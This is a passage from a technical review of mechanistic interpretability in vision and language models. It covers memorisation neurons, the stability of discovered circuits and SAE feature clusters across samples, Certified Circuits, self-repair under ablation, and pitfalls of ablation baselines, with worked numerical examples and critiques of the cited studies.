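Mislabelled images and random noise may be unusually easy to separate, because they have little in common with ordinary data. Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025), in *Memorization Sinks*, compared two kinds of memorised text in small language models. One model trained on 100 children's stories repeated 128 times each, along with 20,000 other stories. In the other model's data, the repeated stories had strings of random tokens attached. The researchers used two methods to find and remove the neurons responsible for the repeated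 text. Erasing the ordinary stories this way damaged the model's general ability more than erasing the random strings did. The low unit counts for mislabelled images may therefore understate how much a typical memorised image shares with the rest of its class.

Ghosal and colleagues also tried to force a separation by training some neurons (the memorisation neurons) only on the repeated stories and the others (the general neurons) only on the remaining stories. The model predicted new text less well than an ordinary one. Removing the memorisation neurons made its predictions even worse, although those neurons had never learned from the other stories. They attribute this to co-adaptation, meaning that the general neurons had come to rely on the memorisation neurons' output during training.

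Removing a cluster might lower the margin on nearly every truck, including new ones, even if the cluster encodes nothing about trucks in general, because other clusters had adjusted to its output. Replacing the cluster's activations with their average instead of zero would reduce this drop if the other clusters relied only on its usual level of output.

Ghosal and colleagues got better results with a method similar to example-tied dropout. Some neurons learn from all the text, and each repeated sequence has its own set of memorisation neurons. They trained models with 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters on ordinary text mixed with repeated stories. Switching off the memorisation neurons closed more than half the gap in prediction error between repeated and new stories, and the model predicted new text as well as one trained normally. Part of the gap remained, so the shared neurons had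 probably memorised some of the repeated text too.

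## Whether the same features are found from different examples

In the tests so far, the cluster stayed fixed while the test images changed. Researchers can also find the cluster again from different images and check whether they get the same features. A cluster can pass either test and fail the other.

### Fixed features on new kinds of image

SAE features can carry information about a class even in images that look quite different from the ones they were learned from. In *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on the outputs of three image encoders, networks that turn a picture into a list of numbers. They then trained one linear classifier to predict the ImageNet class from the SAE features, and another to predict it directly from the encoder's output. They used only ordinary ImageNet photographs to train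 the SAEs and classifiers.

The researchers tested both classifiers on four other datasets with ImageNet classes: new photographs, pencil sketches, photographs chosen because they fool classifiers, and artistic renditions such as paintings and cartoons. Each cell gives the percentage accuracy using the encoder's output, followed by the percentage accuracy using the SAE features.

| Encoder | New photographs | Sketches | Hard photographs | Artistic renditions |
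|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 75.0 → 75.5 | 62.2 → 63.4 | 58.2 → 61.8 | 75.2 → 66.3 |
| CLIP | 70.2 → 72.5 | 53.5 → 53.8 | 42.1 → 39.6 | 57.5 → 55.8 |
| ResNet | 68.6 → 66.4 | 28.8 → 25.4 | 5.0 → 2.6 | 27.3 → 23.2 |

SAE features improved performance on shifted images in only five of the twelve comparisons, although the paper concludes that they improve it. They lowered average accuracy across the four datasets for every encoder, by 0.9 points for DINOv2, 0.4 for CLIP and 3.0 for ResNet. The results better support the conclusion that most of the class information survives. With features learned from photographs, the DINOv2 classifier still assigned 63% of sketches to the correct one of 1,000 classes.

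The experiment involved no ablation, so it doesn't show that the encoders themselves depend on these features. Hayne and colleagues found that a linear classifier can use units that the network ignores. The classifiers could also use all the SAE features at once, so a good overall score doesn't show that a particular truck cluster works on sketches.

Testing a finite set of images leaves the inputs between them untested. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, use verification software to prove that a circuit agrees with the network on every input in a continuous region, such as all versions of a truck photograph in which no pixel changes by more than a small amount. They can also prove that the circuit still matches the network while the values outside the circuit vary over a continuous range, so the result doesn't depend on a single choice of replacement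 value, such as zero or the mean. A third family of guarantees concerns whether the circuit contains unnecessary parts.

In Anani and colleagues' experiments on vision models, the circuits had much stronger guarantees of this kind than circuits from standard methods. They note that exact verification limits the method to small networks and datasets, such as handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and traffic signs. The proof also covers only slightly altered versions of one truck photograph, not other trucks. Because it concerns a circuit that someone has already chosen, it doesn't show whether other examples would have produced the same one.

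### Measuring the overlap

To compare two discovery runs, researchers usually compute the intersection over union, also called the Jaccard index. If the runs return the sets of features $F$ and $F'$, it is

$$J(F,F')=\frac{|F\cap F'|}{|F\cup F'|}.$$

Suppose two runs each return a truck cluster of 40 features, and 30 features are in both. The union has 50 features, so the overlap is 30/50, or 0.6. Three quarters of the features in each cluster are also in the other, although an overlap of 0.6 can sound low.

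The overlap to expect by chance depends on the size of the sets. If each run kept a random share $q$ of all the features, the overlap would be about

$$\frac{q^2}{2q-q^2}=\frac{q}{2-q}.$$

The Jaccard overlap (shared features divided by all features in either set) expected by chance between two random sets of equal size depends on how large they are. It is about 0.05 if each set holds 10% of the features, but 0.54 if each holds 70%. An overlap of 0.6 is therefore strong evidence of agreement between small clusters but weak evidence between large ones. Unequal sizes also limit the overlap. A set of 10 features can't have an overlap above 0.36 with a set of 28, even if the larger set contains all 10.

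Most of the measurements below concern circuits, but they are relevant to clusters because the procedures for finding both share the steps that cause trouble. Researchers score the network's parts on a set of examples, average the scores, and apply a rule that turns small differences into a decision to include or exclude a part. Clustering by connection weights is the exception, since it uses no examples.

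A new run numbers its clusters differently, so the experimenter has to match clusters between runs before comparing them, for instance by class label. If one run returns two truck clusters and the other returns one, it would be fairer to merge the two first, because matching clusters one to one would understate the agreement. SAE features can only be compared within the same SAE, because separately trained SAEs learn different sets of features, as Flovik's ten SAEs did.

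### Twenty circuits for each class

The most direct measurement for image classes comes from *Seeing Through Circuits* (Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues, April 2026), a study of circuits in two vision transformers, ViT-B trained on ImageNet and a version of CLIP. The circuits consist of connections between attention heads and blocks of neurons, rather than the heads and blocks themselves.

To find the circuit for a class, they pair each photograph with a copy in which software has removed the object and filled the gap with plausible background. They then replace the value of each connection, one at a time, with its value from the altered copy. If this barely changes the score for the class, they leave the connection out of the circuit. Both pictures have the same background, so a connection that carries only information about the road behind a truck has about the same value in each and is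 left out. The method would still not rule out a connection that carries only information about the truck's red paint, because the paint is removed along with the truck.

The researchers repeated this 20 times for each of ten classes, including garbage trucks. Each run used a sample of 128 images that the network classified correctly. Most of the photographs differed between any two runs. ImageNet has about 1,200 training images per class, so two samples would share about 14 images if they were drawn from all of these.

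The researchers counted how often each connection appeared in the 20 circuits for a class and pooled the counts over the ten classes. They report that 34.5% of "all edges" appeared in at least 90% of the circuits for a class. "All edges" almost certainly means the connections that appeared in at least one of the 20 circuits for a class, not every connection in the network. If 34.5% of the network's connections were in at least 90% of the circuits, the average circuit would contain at least 31% of the network's connections, but in ViT-B the circuits needed fewer than 10% to reach almost perfect accuracy.

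On this reading, the figure depends on the number of runs, because each new run can add connections that no earlier run selected, raising the total and lowering the percentage. The figure also understates how much of a typical circuit is stable. Suppose the 20 runs select 1,000 different connections, of which 345 appear in 19 runs and the other 655 in 10 runs each. An average circuit then contains about 328 of the stable connections and 328 of the others, so about half of it is stable.

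The overlap between two circuits for the same class was moderate, at 0.6 to 0.8, but far above the 0.05 expected by chance for circuits with a tenth of the connections. A method that returned the same connections for every class would get perfect overlap, so it matters that circuits for the same class were also more alike than circuits for different classes. Related classes overlapped more than unrelated ones. The circuit for one breed of corgi resembled the circuit for another, and the circuit for revolvers was closest to those for rifles.

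Stability also rose steadily as the researchers increased the sample from 8 images to 16, 32, 64 and 128. So part of the variation between small samples is noise, which more images can reduce. In both networks, connections that start from attention heads were the least stable.

Żukowska and colleagues interpret the remaining variation as redundancy, meaning that several partly different circuits can do the same job. Because their method removes connections one after another, redundancy would make the resulting circuits vary between samples. If a network can recognise a truck from either its wheels or its cargo bed, removing the wheel connection makes the cargo-bed connection essential, and a slight difference between samples can determine which is removed first. The effect of sample size doesn't settle whether redundancy is the right explanation, since with a larger sample the method would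 also keep the same one of two backups more often. A better test would be to remove the connections unique to each of two differing circuits, first separately and then together, and see whether only the joint removal harms recognition.

### Why a few examples can change the result

To find out where the instability begins, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, looked at the scores that go into a circuit before any averaging. They used GPT-2-small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B, on simple language tasks such as choosing the right name, making a verb agree with its noun, and naming a later year than the one in the prompt. The importance of a connection $e$ for a prompt $x$ is

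$$S(e,x,\tilde x)=Y\big(x,M_e(\tilde x)\big)-Y\big(x,M_e(x)\big),$$

where $\tilde x$ is an altered version of the prompt, $M_e$ is the value that the connection carries, and $Y$ measures how strongly the model prefers the right answer.

When these scores were computed exactly in GPT-2-small, the standard deviation of a connection's score across prompts was often close to half its mean. Most circuit methods save time by estimating the scores from gradients, and with those estimates the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

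Averaging reduces this variation, but features near the cutoff can still change places. Suppose two features have true average attributions of 1.00 and 0.95, each with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the cluster has room for only one. If the two vary independently, a sample of 100 images ranks them in the wrong order 24% of the time, and a sample of 400 images does so 8% of the time. A cluster with many features near the cutoff will therefore differ between runs, although its strongest members hardly change.

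The researchers then measured the overlap between whole circuits after three kinds of change to the prompts. The table gives averages over models and tasks.

| Change to the prompts | Average overlap | Prompts on which circuit and model disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Resample the same prompts, with repeats | 0.56 | 44% |
| Generate new prompts of the same kind | 0.79 | 30% |
| Reword the prompts | 0.80 | 15% |

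Oddly, reusing the same prompts produced more variation than generating new ones. Resampling with repeats is meant to imitate the variation between fresh datasets of the same size, so the first two rows should be similar. Méloux and colleagues suggest that the general mechanism is more robust to changes in wording than to sampling noise. But new prompts also bring sampling noise, so this can't be the full explanation. The rows may also differ in other ways. For example, the last one leaves out the verb task, on which circuits for one of the Llama models disagreed with the model on about three quarters of prompts.

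Some of the circuits were too small and inaccurate for their instability to mean much. In the instruction-tuned Llama model, circuits for the name task had only 3 to 12 connections and gave a different answer from the model on at least 69% of prompts. When two circuits have six connections each, a difference of one connection lowers their overlap to 0.71. If a circuit doesn't reproduce the model's answers, its instability is poor evidence that the model's own mechanism is hard to identify.

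The choice of method, like the choice of prompts, affected which connections were found. For the task about years, when the researchers changed how they averaged the scores and which replacement values they used, the resulting circuit had an overlap of only 0.086 with a reference circuit. The overlap could not have exceeded 0.36, because one circuit had 10 connections and the other had 28, but the reported value still implies that they shared only three.

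The researchers tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable if its average overlap is above 0.8 across at least 100 resampled datasets. For clusters, I would also include the overlap expected by chance, since 0.8 is much more impressive for sets that contain 5% of the features than for sets that contain 70%.

They also point out that the measure treats all connections as equally important, which could hide a stable core. One remedy would be to weight each feature by its attribution, $a_i$ in one run and $a'_i$ in the other, with zero for a feature that the run left out:

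$$J_w=\frac{\sum_i\min(a_i,a'_i)}{\sum_i\max(a_i,a'_i)}.$$

Suppose the truck clusters from two runs share 30 features that contribute 3 each to the truck score, and each cluster also has 10 unique features that contribute 0.3 each. The plain overlap is 30/50, or 0.6, but the weighted overlap is 90/96, or 0.94, because the unique features contribute little to the score.

### Keeping only the stable parts

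Anani and colleagues try to remove the instability by leaving out the parts that cause it. Their method, Certified Circuits, works with any procedure that turns a set of examples into a circuit:

1. Delete each example from the dataset at random, with probability $p_{\text{del}}$.
2. Run the discovery procedure on the examples that remain.
3. Repeat this 1,000 times and count how often each component ends up in the circuit.
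4. Include a component if its share of the votes is above a threshold $\tau$, and exclude it if its share is below $1-\tau$. Otherwise abstain, which also leaves it out of the final circuit.

Suppose the threshold is 0.95 and the method is run 1,000 times. It includes a wheel channel selected in 990 runs and excludes a bird channel selected in 12. It abstains on a cargo-bed channel selected in 700 runs, which a simple majority vote would have included. A statistical correction accounts for the risk that these runs give a misleading estimate of the true selection frequencies.

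The method comes with a guarantee for a limited number of edits to the dataset, where an edit adds, deletes or replaces one example. The number is

$$r=\left\lfloor\frac{\log(1.5-\tau)}{\log p_{\text{del}}}\right\rfloor,$$

with the brackets meaning that we round down. The formula follows from a simple observation. If two datasets differ by $r$ edits, there is a probability of $p_{\text{del}}^{\,r}$ that the random deletion removes every edited example. What remains is then the same for both datasets, and so is the circuit. The edits can therefore change a component's share of the votes by at most $1-p_{\text{del}}^{\,r}$. A component that starts above $\tau$ keeps its majority as long as

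$$\tau-(1-p_{\text{del}}^{\,r})\ge 0.5,$$

and solving this for $r$ gives the formula.

For images, the default settings are $p_{\text{del}}=0.6$ and $\tau=0.95$. The formula gives $\log 0.55/\log 0.6=1.17$, which rounds down to one edit. Replacing one photograph can lower a component's share by at most 0.4, so a share above 0.95 stays above 0.55 and the component keeps its majority. With two edits, the share could fall by 0.64, to 0.31, so a majority is no longer guaranteed.

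This calculation also shows that the guarantee is weaker than the paper claims. According to the theorem, every decision to include or exclude a component stays the same after the edit, so the circuit would not change. But the proof establishes only that the majority stays the same. If a component's share falls from 0.96 to 0.60, it still has a majority but is below the 0.95 threshold, so the method would abstain and the component would drop out of the circuit. By this argument, even a component selected in every run could fall to 0.6. The proof does rule out a switch from certified inclusion to certified exclusion, or the reverse.

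A guarantee against one edit also covers only a small change. Each image dataset in the main experiments had 50 photographs, so one edit replaces 2% of them, whereas a new sample of trucks would replace them all. The researchers reached guarantees of 59 edits for images by using 1,000 photographs per class and deleting 99% of them in each run. With only 50 photographs, that deletion rate leaves at most about three photographs and sometimes none, and the circuits get worse.

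The researchers also ran the default method 40 times with different random deletions and found an average overlap of 0.973. This shows that 1,000 runs are enough to get a repeatable answer. But all 40 repetitions started from the same 50 photographs for each class, so the result doesn't measure whether different photographs would lead to the same features.

### Accuracy on one class

The main evidence that these circuits capture a class is their accuracy. For each of 100 ImageNet classes, Anani and colleagues scored 3,840 channels in ResNet-101 for relevance to the class and kept the highest-scoring fraction as the circuit. They then set the other channels to zero and measured accuracy on images of that class. The table compares the full network with an ordinary circuit and a certified one.

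| Test images | Full network | Ordinary circuit | Certified circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.95 |
| ImageNet-A: photographs that fool classifiers | 0.07 | 0.60 | 0.94 |
| OOD-CV: unusual settings, poses and weather | 0.20 | 0.73 | 0.93 |
| ImageNet-C: blurred photographs | 0.57 | 0.72 | 0.92 |
| ImageNet-O: objects outside the 1,000 classes | 0.81 | 0.93 | 0.98 |

Two choices make the circuits score higher than they would on fresh data. The ImageNet row uses the same 50 photographs per class that produced the circuits. In every row, the researchers also tried a range of circuit sizes and reported the one with the highest accuracy on the test images. Both choices apply to ordinary circuits as well, so they inflate the scores more than the difference between the two kinds of circuit.

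The larger problem is that the researchers tested each circuit only on its own class, so a pruned network that always answered with that class would get a perfect score. The main results and appendices do not include the false-positive check from the previous section, which would measure how often the truck circuit answers "truck" for ImageNet photographs of other classes.

Pruning could easily create such a bias, because it removes channels that support other answers. Suppose the full network gives a difficult truck photograph a score of 3 for truck and 5 for bus. Removing most of the bus channels lowers the bus score to 1, so the network now classifies the photograph correctly. On a photograph of a cat, the full network scores 2 for truck and 8 for cat. If the same pruning lowers the cat score to 1, the network classifies the cat as a truck. The researchers attribute the fall in accuracy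 as circuits get larger to the "competing or spurious features" that larger circuits bring in. But the competing features may be necessary for recognising other classes.

The ImageNet-A result supports the same conclusion. The full network classifies 7% of these photographs correctly and the certified circuit classifies 94% correctly, so on at least 87% of them the circuit is right where the network is wrong. A faithful circuit would reproduce the network's mistakes as well as its successes, so this circuit fails to explain what the network computes on most of the images. The method might still be a good way to build a detector for one class.

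ImageNet-O comes closest to a test on other objects. Its photographs show things that belong to none of the 1,000 classes, so the class counted as correct is never in the picture. The certified circuits still gave that class for 98% of the photographs, compared with 81% for the full network. We would expect this if pruning makes a network more likely to name the circuit's class whatever the picture shows.

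The bias may not explain the whole difference between certified and ordinary circuits. On ImageNet-A, the best certified circuits reached an accuracy of 0.94 and the best ordinary ones reached 0.60, though they kept similar shares of the channels (34% and 40%). Majority voting over the same 1,000 runs also did worse than certification, so the strict threshold contributes something beyond averaging. It might select better truck features or remove more of the features that support other classes, and we can't tell which from accuracy on trucks. The advantage also depends on the network, since certification changed the best accuracy in a vision transformer by no more than about two points.

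The tests on GPT-2-small avoid the problem because the right answer changes from prompt to prompt, so a circuit that always gave the same name would fail the name task. On new prompts of the same kind, both certified and ordinary circuits were 100% accurate, but the certified ones had 38% to 75% fewer connections. On a harder version with added distractions, certified circuits got 91% right, compared with 85% for ordinary circuits and 79% for the full model. These results are better evidence that the discarded connections were unnecessary, but they come from circuits for tasks, not for classes.

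### Other evidence that the stable parts belong to the class

Anani and colleagues also looked at the pictures that activate each channel most. In the circuit for digital watches, the certified channels responded to watch faces and dials. The channels the method abstained on responded mostly to things that often appear with a watch, such as hands and wrists. Dropping them made the circuit 34% smaller and raised its accuracy by 26%.

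This supports the idea that unstable channels often track incidental details, at least in the classes shown. A detail that appears in only some of the photographs will get votes only when enough of those photographs remain after the deletion. But a wrist that appeared in nearly every photograph would pass the same filter, so stability can't distinguish a class from things that almost always appear with it. The pictures also show only what activates a channel, not how it affects the output.

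The researchers repeated the discovery on each shifted dataset and compared the new circuits with the ImageNet circuits for the same classes, which gives evidence that doesn't depend on accuracy. Certified circuits generally had a higher median overlap than ordinary ones, and the overlap varied less between classes. The gains were largest for OOD-CV and ImageNet-A. ImageNet-O was an exception. Its overlap varied widely under both methods, which is unsurprising since its photographs don't show the classes being tested.

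A circuit that always outputs "truck" gets no advantage in this comparison. The certified circuits do not benefit from size either, because they are smaller than the ordinary ones and would overlap less by chance. Some improvement was to be expected, however, since the method discards the components whose selection depends on the sample. The remaining components could include channels that score highly for almost every class. The researchers could check this by comparing circuits across classes, as Żukowska and colleagues did. If the truck circuits from photographs and from shifted images overlapped by 0.7, and truck and cat circuits also overlapped by 0.7, the stable components would be part of general visual processing rather than specific to trucks.

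## When a clear ablation result misleads

Ablating a cluster can change nothing even when the cluster matters, and it can ruin accuracy on a class even when the cluster encodes something else. Some of these misleading results occur because the rest of the network compensates for the ablated cluster. Others come from the replacement values, the SAE or the test images.

### Later layers that compensate

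Suppose a wheel cluster adds 3 to the truck score directly, but zeroing it lowers the score by only 1. Later layers must have changed their output in a way that restored the other 2. Researchers call this self-repair and measure it as

$$\text{self-repair}=\Delta s-\Delta s_{\text{direct}},$$

where $\Delta s$ is the change in the score and $\Delta s_{\text{direct}}$ is the change in the part's own contribution to it. Here that is −1 − (−3), or 2.

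In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied self-repair in a language model with 7 billion parameters, using prompts about facts, such as which sport a player is known for. They ablated one attention layer by replacing its output with its output on other prompts. In their examples, a later attention layer then contributed much more to the answer. Some later layers of neurons had been lowering the answer's score, and they lowered it less after the ablation. For most prompts and layers, ablation did less damage than the layer's direct contribution would suggest. The model was trained without dropout, so parts of it had not been switched off during training.

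Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the same effect when they removed single attention heads from models in several families and tested them on ordinary text. The repair was usually partial, and it varied so much from word to word that an average for a head is a poor guide to any one prediction. Sometimes it exceeded the head's original contribution, so removing the head improved the prediction.

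Part of this repair needs no backup at all. Just before computing its output scores, a transformer divides its activations by a factor $S$ that reflects their overall size. Removing a head usually makes the activations smaller, so the new factor $S'$ is smaller too, and dividing by it enlarges everything that remains. If the removal affects nothing else, the score changes by

$$\Delta s=\left(\frac{S}{S'}-1\right)s+\frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta s_{\text{direct}}.$$

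Suppose the score is 15, the head contributes 0.5 of it, and $S/S'$ is 1.02. Ablating the head then lowers the score by 0.21 instead of 0.5, because the 2% rescaling offsets more than half of the head's contribution. Rushing and Nanda say rescaling may account for 30% of self-repair. Rescaling multiplies all the output scores by roughly the same factor, so it can widen the margins between them but can't turn a wrong answer into a right one.

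Other self-repair comes from components that normally lower the score of the answer the model is about to give. In one GPT-2-small task, choosing the right name to end a sentence, *Copy Suppression* (2023) traces 39% of the self-repair to two such attention heads. When an ablation weakens the model's prediction, these heads lower its score less.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that this kind of opposition explains self-repair in general, and that nothing switches on when a part is removed. They had four language models judge whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried between 53% and 57% of the total effect on the verdict. They moved these neurons' activations step by step towards their values on a matched statement with the opposite truth value, and measured what later units contributed at each step.

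They express each step as a dose, $\lambda$. It is 1 when the neuron has its normal value, 0 halfway between the two statements, and −1 when the neuron has the value for the opposite statement. Within this range, the contribution of a later unit $r$ was close to a straight line:

$$E_r(\lambda)=\text{own}_r+\gamma_r\lambda.$$

A unit with a negative $\gamma_r$ is a counterweight. If $\text{own}_r$ is 0.5 and $\gamma_r$ is −1.5, the unit lowers the margin by 1 in the intact model and raises it by 0.5 when the dose is 0. If a unit were instead a backup that switched on only after a loss, its contribution would stay flat at first and then rise as the dose fell. Of the 81 later units tested, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights.

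The straight-line fit is weaker evidence than it seems, because almost any smooth response looks straight over a short range. Lines fitted at three doses predicted the results at two intermediate doses well, but the researchers acknowledge that other smooth curves could also fit. They chose units whose weights point towards words about truth or falsity, so the share of counterweights may differ among other units. On a second task, choosing names in GPT-2-small, seven of the ten attention heads that their intervention could reach followed the straight line, and all seven were counterweights. Rescaling explained at most 4.5% of the responses they checked, far below Rushing and Nanda's 30%. The two figures need not conflict, because replacing a neuron's value with another natural one does not necessarily shrink the activations as removing a head does.

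The disagreement affects how we should read a small ablation effect. If a counterweight always cancels two thirds of the wheel cluster's signal, a fall of 1 accurately measures the cluster's net effect. But if a backup takes over only after the removal, the same fall understates what the cluster does in the intact network. Either way, reporting the direct contribution beside the ablation effect shows which clusters need a closer look. This evidence comes from language models, so the size of the problem in image classifiers is uncertain.

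### Removing clusters together

A second cluster can also hide the loss without changing its output. If a network recognises trucks from either wheels or cargo beds, the cargo-bed cluster may be equally active with and without the wheel cluster. Joint ablation can detect both this redundancy and active compensation. For clusters $A$ and $B$, the quantity to compute on each image is the interaction

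$$I_{AB}(x)=\Delta_{A\cup B}(x)-\Delta_A(x)-\Delta_B(x).$$

Suppose ablating the wheel cluster lowers the margin by 0.3, ablating the cargo-bed cluster lowers it by 0.2, and ablating both lowers it by 4. The interaction is 4 − 0.3 − 0.2 = 3.5, so most of the drop appears only when both clusters are missing.

*Conditional Co-Ablation* reports a case from the name task in GPT-2-small. Three attention heads are mainly responsible for copying the right name into the output, yet removing them lowers the margin only from 2.57 to 2.29. Their removal also raises the direct contribution of eight backup heads from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing both groups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

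Twelve clusters form only 66 pairs, but testing pairs can miss redundancy among larger groups. If any one of three clusters is sufficient on its own, removing two still leaves a sufficient third. The researchers therefore remove a whole suspected set first, then measure how much the effect of removing each other component grows. They also prove that this second measurement is sometimes necessary, because a backup that does nothing in the intact network can be indistinguishable from an irrelevant component on every measurement of that network.

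Joint ablation needs its own control, because removing two clusters disturbs the network more than removing one. To test whether the disturbance alone exposed the backups, the researchers replaced the three main heads with other sets of three heads from similar depths that did similar damage when removed. The method then failed to find the backups, scoring 0.40 where guessing scores 0.5. For a pair of clusters, a simple equivalent control removes the wheel cluster together with random features matched to the cargo-bed cluster.

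Freezing can distinguish compensation from redundancy. Researchers remove the main heads but hold the backups at their output from the intact network. If the backups were compensating by changing their output, the damage they had offset reappears. In GPT-2-small, freezing the eight known backups lowered the margin by a further 0.57. In the wheel and cargo-bed example, freezing would change nothing because the cargo-bed cluster's output never changed, but joint ablation would still reveal the redundancy.

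The method is less reliable outside this well-studied circuit. In 11 of 12 tests covering four kinds of mechanism, its scores agreed in direction with the repair measured by freezing, but the average rank agreement across all 12 was only 0.12. A joint ablation may show no effect because it left out the right partner.

### Activations outside the normal range

A large ablation effect can also mislead. If ablating a cluster gives later layers values they never receive in normal use, the damage may come from how those layers respond to the values rather than from the loss of the cluster.

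Ahmad and colleagues' dose shows how far a replacement lies from natural values. For a feature with activation $a$ on one input and $a'$ on its matched counterpart, replacing the activation with $v$ gives a dose of

$$\lambda(v)=\frac{2(m-v)}{a'-a},\qquad m=\frac{a+a'}{2}.$$

Suppose a feature has an activation of 5 on a photograph of a truck and 4 on an edited version with a car in the truck's place. On a dose scale where the truck is +1 and the car is −1, setting the feature to zero gives a dose of −9. This ablation is meant to remove the evidence for a truck, but it moves the feature much further in the car's direction than a real car would. Mean ablation can overshoot or undershoot the car's value. If the feature's average over the reference set is 4, the dose is −1, the same as swapping in the car. If the average is 6, the dose is 3, and the ablation strengthens the evidence for a truck.

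When Ahmad and colleagues computed the doses for their own neurons, zero and mean ablation gave a different dose for each pair of statements, and some doses were outside the natural range. Mean ablation was close to neutral on average, but pairs with nearly equal activations got extreme doses because the formula divides by the difference between them. The response also stopped changing linearly with dose beyond −1 and levelled off, so an effect measured at −9 is a poor guide to what the feature does between 1 and −1.

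The choice of replacement value can even reverse a component's apparent effect. Rushing and Nanda removed an attention head in the last layer of Pythia-160M, a small language model. This could affect only the final rescaling of the activations, because nothing else comes after that layer's attention heads in this model. On some words where the head had supported the right answer, setting its output to zero raised that answer's score. Zeroing had shrunk the activations, and the rescaling then raised the score by more than the loss of the head lowered it.

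The loss in accuracy can be large. An image classifier lost about nine more percentage points when Pochinkov and colleagues ablated it using values from unusual inputs instead of zeros.

One check is to plot each replacement value against the feature's values on ordinary images. Any one SAE feature is zero on most images, but setting a whole cluster to zero can still create an unnatural combination, because a photograph whose other features indicate a truck rarely has every feature in the truck cluster at zero. A second check is to reduce the cluster's activity in steps. If the margin falls steadily while the values stay in their natural range, the effect isn't an artefact of an extreme value. If the margin falls only at the last step, the effect may be such an artefact. Swapping in activations from a matched image, such as the edited one with a car, keeps each feature at a naturally occurring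 value.

### A cluster that depends on the SAE

Researchers can compare the effects of removing features across separately trained SAEs, even though they can't compare the lists of features themselves. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (Li, 2026) compares these effects for two image encoders, DINOv2 and SigLIP.

Li trained five SAEs in each of three settings and sampled 128 features from each. Each feature got one match in every other SAE in its setting, chosen so that the directions of matched features agreed as closely as possible overall. Li removed a feature, separately removed its match, and compared the resulting changes in the encoder's output, $\delta$ and $\delta'$, over 500 images that had not trained the SAEs:

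$$\epsilon=\frac{\sum\lVert\delta'-\delta\rVert^2}{\sum\lVert\delta\rVert^2}.$$

The pair agreed if $\epsilon$ was at most 0.25. A match whose removal has the same effect at half the size just passes.

| Encoder and layer | Features in each SAE | Matched pairs that agree | Features that agree with their match in all four other SAEs |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 6,144 | 12% | 8% |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 6,144 | 41% | 33% |
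| DINOv2, layer 11 | 3,072 | 70% | 58% |

None of 3,200 pairs per setting agreed when the second SAE had random directions, and none of 4,608 agreed when Li shuffled the matches among trained features. The agreement between real matches is therefore not due to chance. But in the weakest setting, removing a feature usually had a different effect from removing its counterpart in another SAE.

SAE size made a large difference. In an earlier trial on DINOv2's layer 11, SAEs with 6,144 features agreed on 41% of pairs, while those with 3,072 agreed on 70%. The layer 6 SAEs were also unusually dense, averaging 552 active features per image patch, so depth may not be the only reason for their low score. Li trained every SAE on just 4,000 images, and larger training sets might give different results.

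Similar directions do not guarantee similar effects, because two features can write in the same direction while being active on different parts of an image. At the layer where Li removes the features, the error is

$$1+r^2-2rc\rho,$$

where $c$ is the cosine between their directions, $\rho$ is the cosine between their activations across image patches, and $r$ is the ratio of their overall strengths. With $c=0.95$, $\rho=0.7$ and $r=1$, the error is 0.67, well above the limit, although the directions nearly coincide. This calculation predicted the outcome at the encoder's output correctly for all but 23 to 34 of the 2,560 pairs in each setting. It is also cheaper, because it runs none of the later layers. At DINOv2 layer 6, it took about 0.01 seconds per pair, compared with about 1.1 seconds for the full test.

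Clusters might agree across SAEs better than single features do if one SAE uses several features for what another represents with one. Li tested this by replacing each match with a weighted combination of all the second SAE's features, but the number of agreeing pairs rose only slightly, for example from 304 to 345 at DINOv2 layer 6. However, Li cites work by Gerasimov and colleagues that found groups of directions can recur across SAEs even when single features don't. Flovik's ten SAEs also gave nearly identical suppression curves, but these were for dominant class features right before the output.

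Li's experiment measured changes in an encoder's output, not in class margins. To adapt the test to the truck cluster, researchers could train several SAEs, repeat the clustering and labelling in each, and compare how much ablating the cluster lowers the class margin on the same images. If a truck cluster appears in only one of five SAEs, it may reflect that SAE more than the network.

### Features that mix several meanings

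Even within one SAE, a feature may not correspond to one recognisable thing. Sharma (2026), in *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, examined a classifier that sorts photographs into 70 families of aircraft with 92.2% accuracy. Sharma used an SAE with 8,192 features to decompose the activations of the classifier's last feature stage, then picked eight features that each had a clear visual theme. None responded only to its theme. One responded mainly to rear landing gear but also to engines. Another responded mainly to the fairings on the underside of wings but also to various parts of the fuselage.

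A label such as "landing gear" would therefore misdescribe the first feature. The landing-gear feature also looks like a class feature, because the 50 image patches that activated it most all came from photographs of the Boeing 737. But suppressing it across the whole image lowered the margin on those examples by only 0.11 and changed no predictions.

Sharma compared the effects of two kinds of ablation, averaged over the eight features. One blurred the part of the photograph where the feature was most active, covering up to nine of the 49 positions in the feature map. The other suppressed the feature inside the network.

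| Ablation | Fall in margin | Predictions changed |
|---|---|---|
| Blur the region around the feature | 4.91 | 22.0% |
| Blur a random region | 1.11 | 4.5% |
| Suppress the feature everywhere | 0.11 | 0% |
| Suppress a random feature everywhere | 0.00 | 0% |

The contrast between the two ablations is less surprising than it looks, because blurring removes everything in the region, whatever feature represents it. The zero in the last column is also uninformative. An average fall of 4.91 changed only 22% of predictions, so most margins were probably too large for a fall of 0.11 to change the prediction. The random-feature control is weak too, because most of the random features were probably inactive.

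Sharma suggests that evidence for a class is spread over several features and places, so removing one feature may understate the role of the wider concept. Researchers can check this by removing related features together, such as every feature that responds to landing gear, and comparing the result with removing other equally active features from the same images. They should also check the feature's label by measuring the effect separately on images where the feature responds to landing gear and images where it responds to engines.

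### A class-wide cluster that encodes the wrong thing

Ablating a cluster may affect every image of a class because the cluster detects something that always accompanies the class. If every truck in the data is on a road, a road cluster can be mistaken for a truck cluster. Ablating it would lower the margin on new trucks on roads, and researchers would find the cluster again in new samples drawn from the same data.

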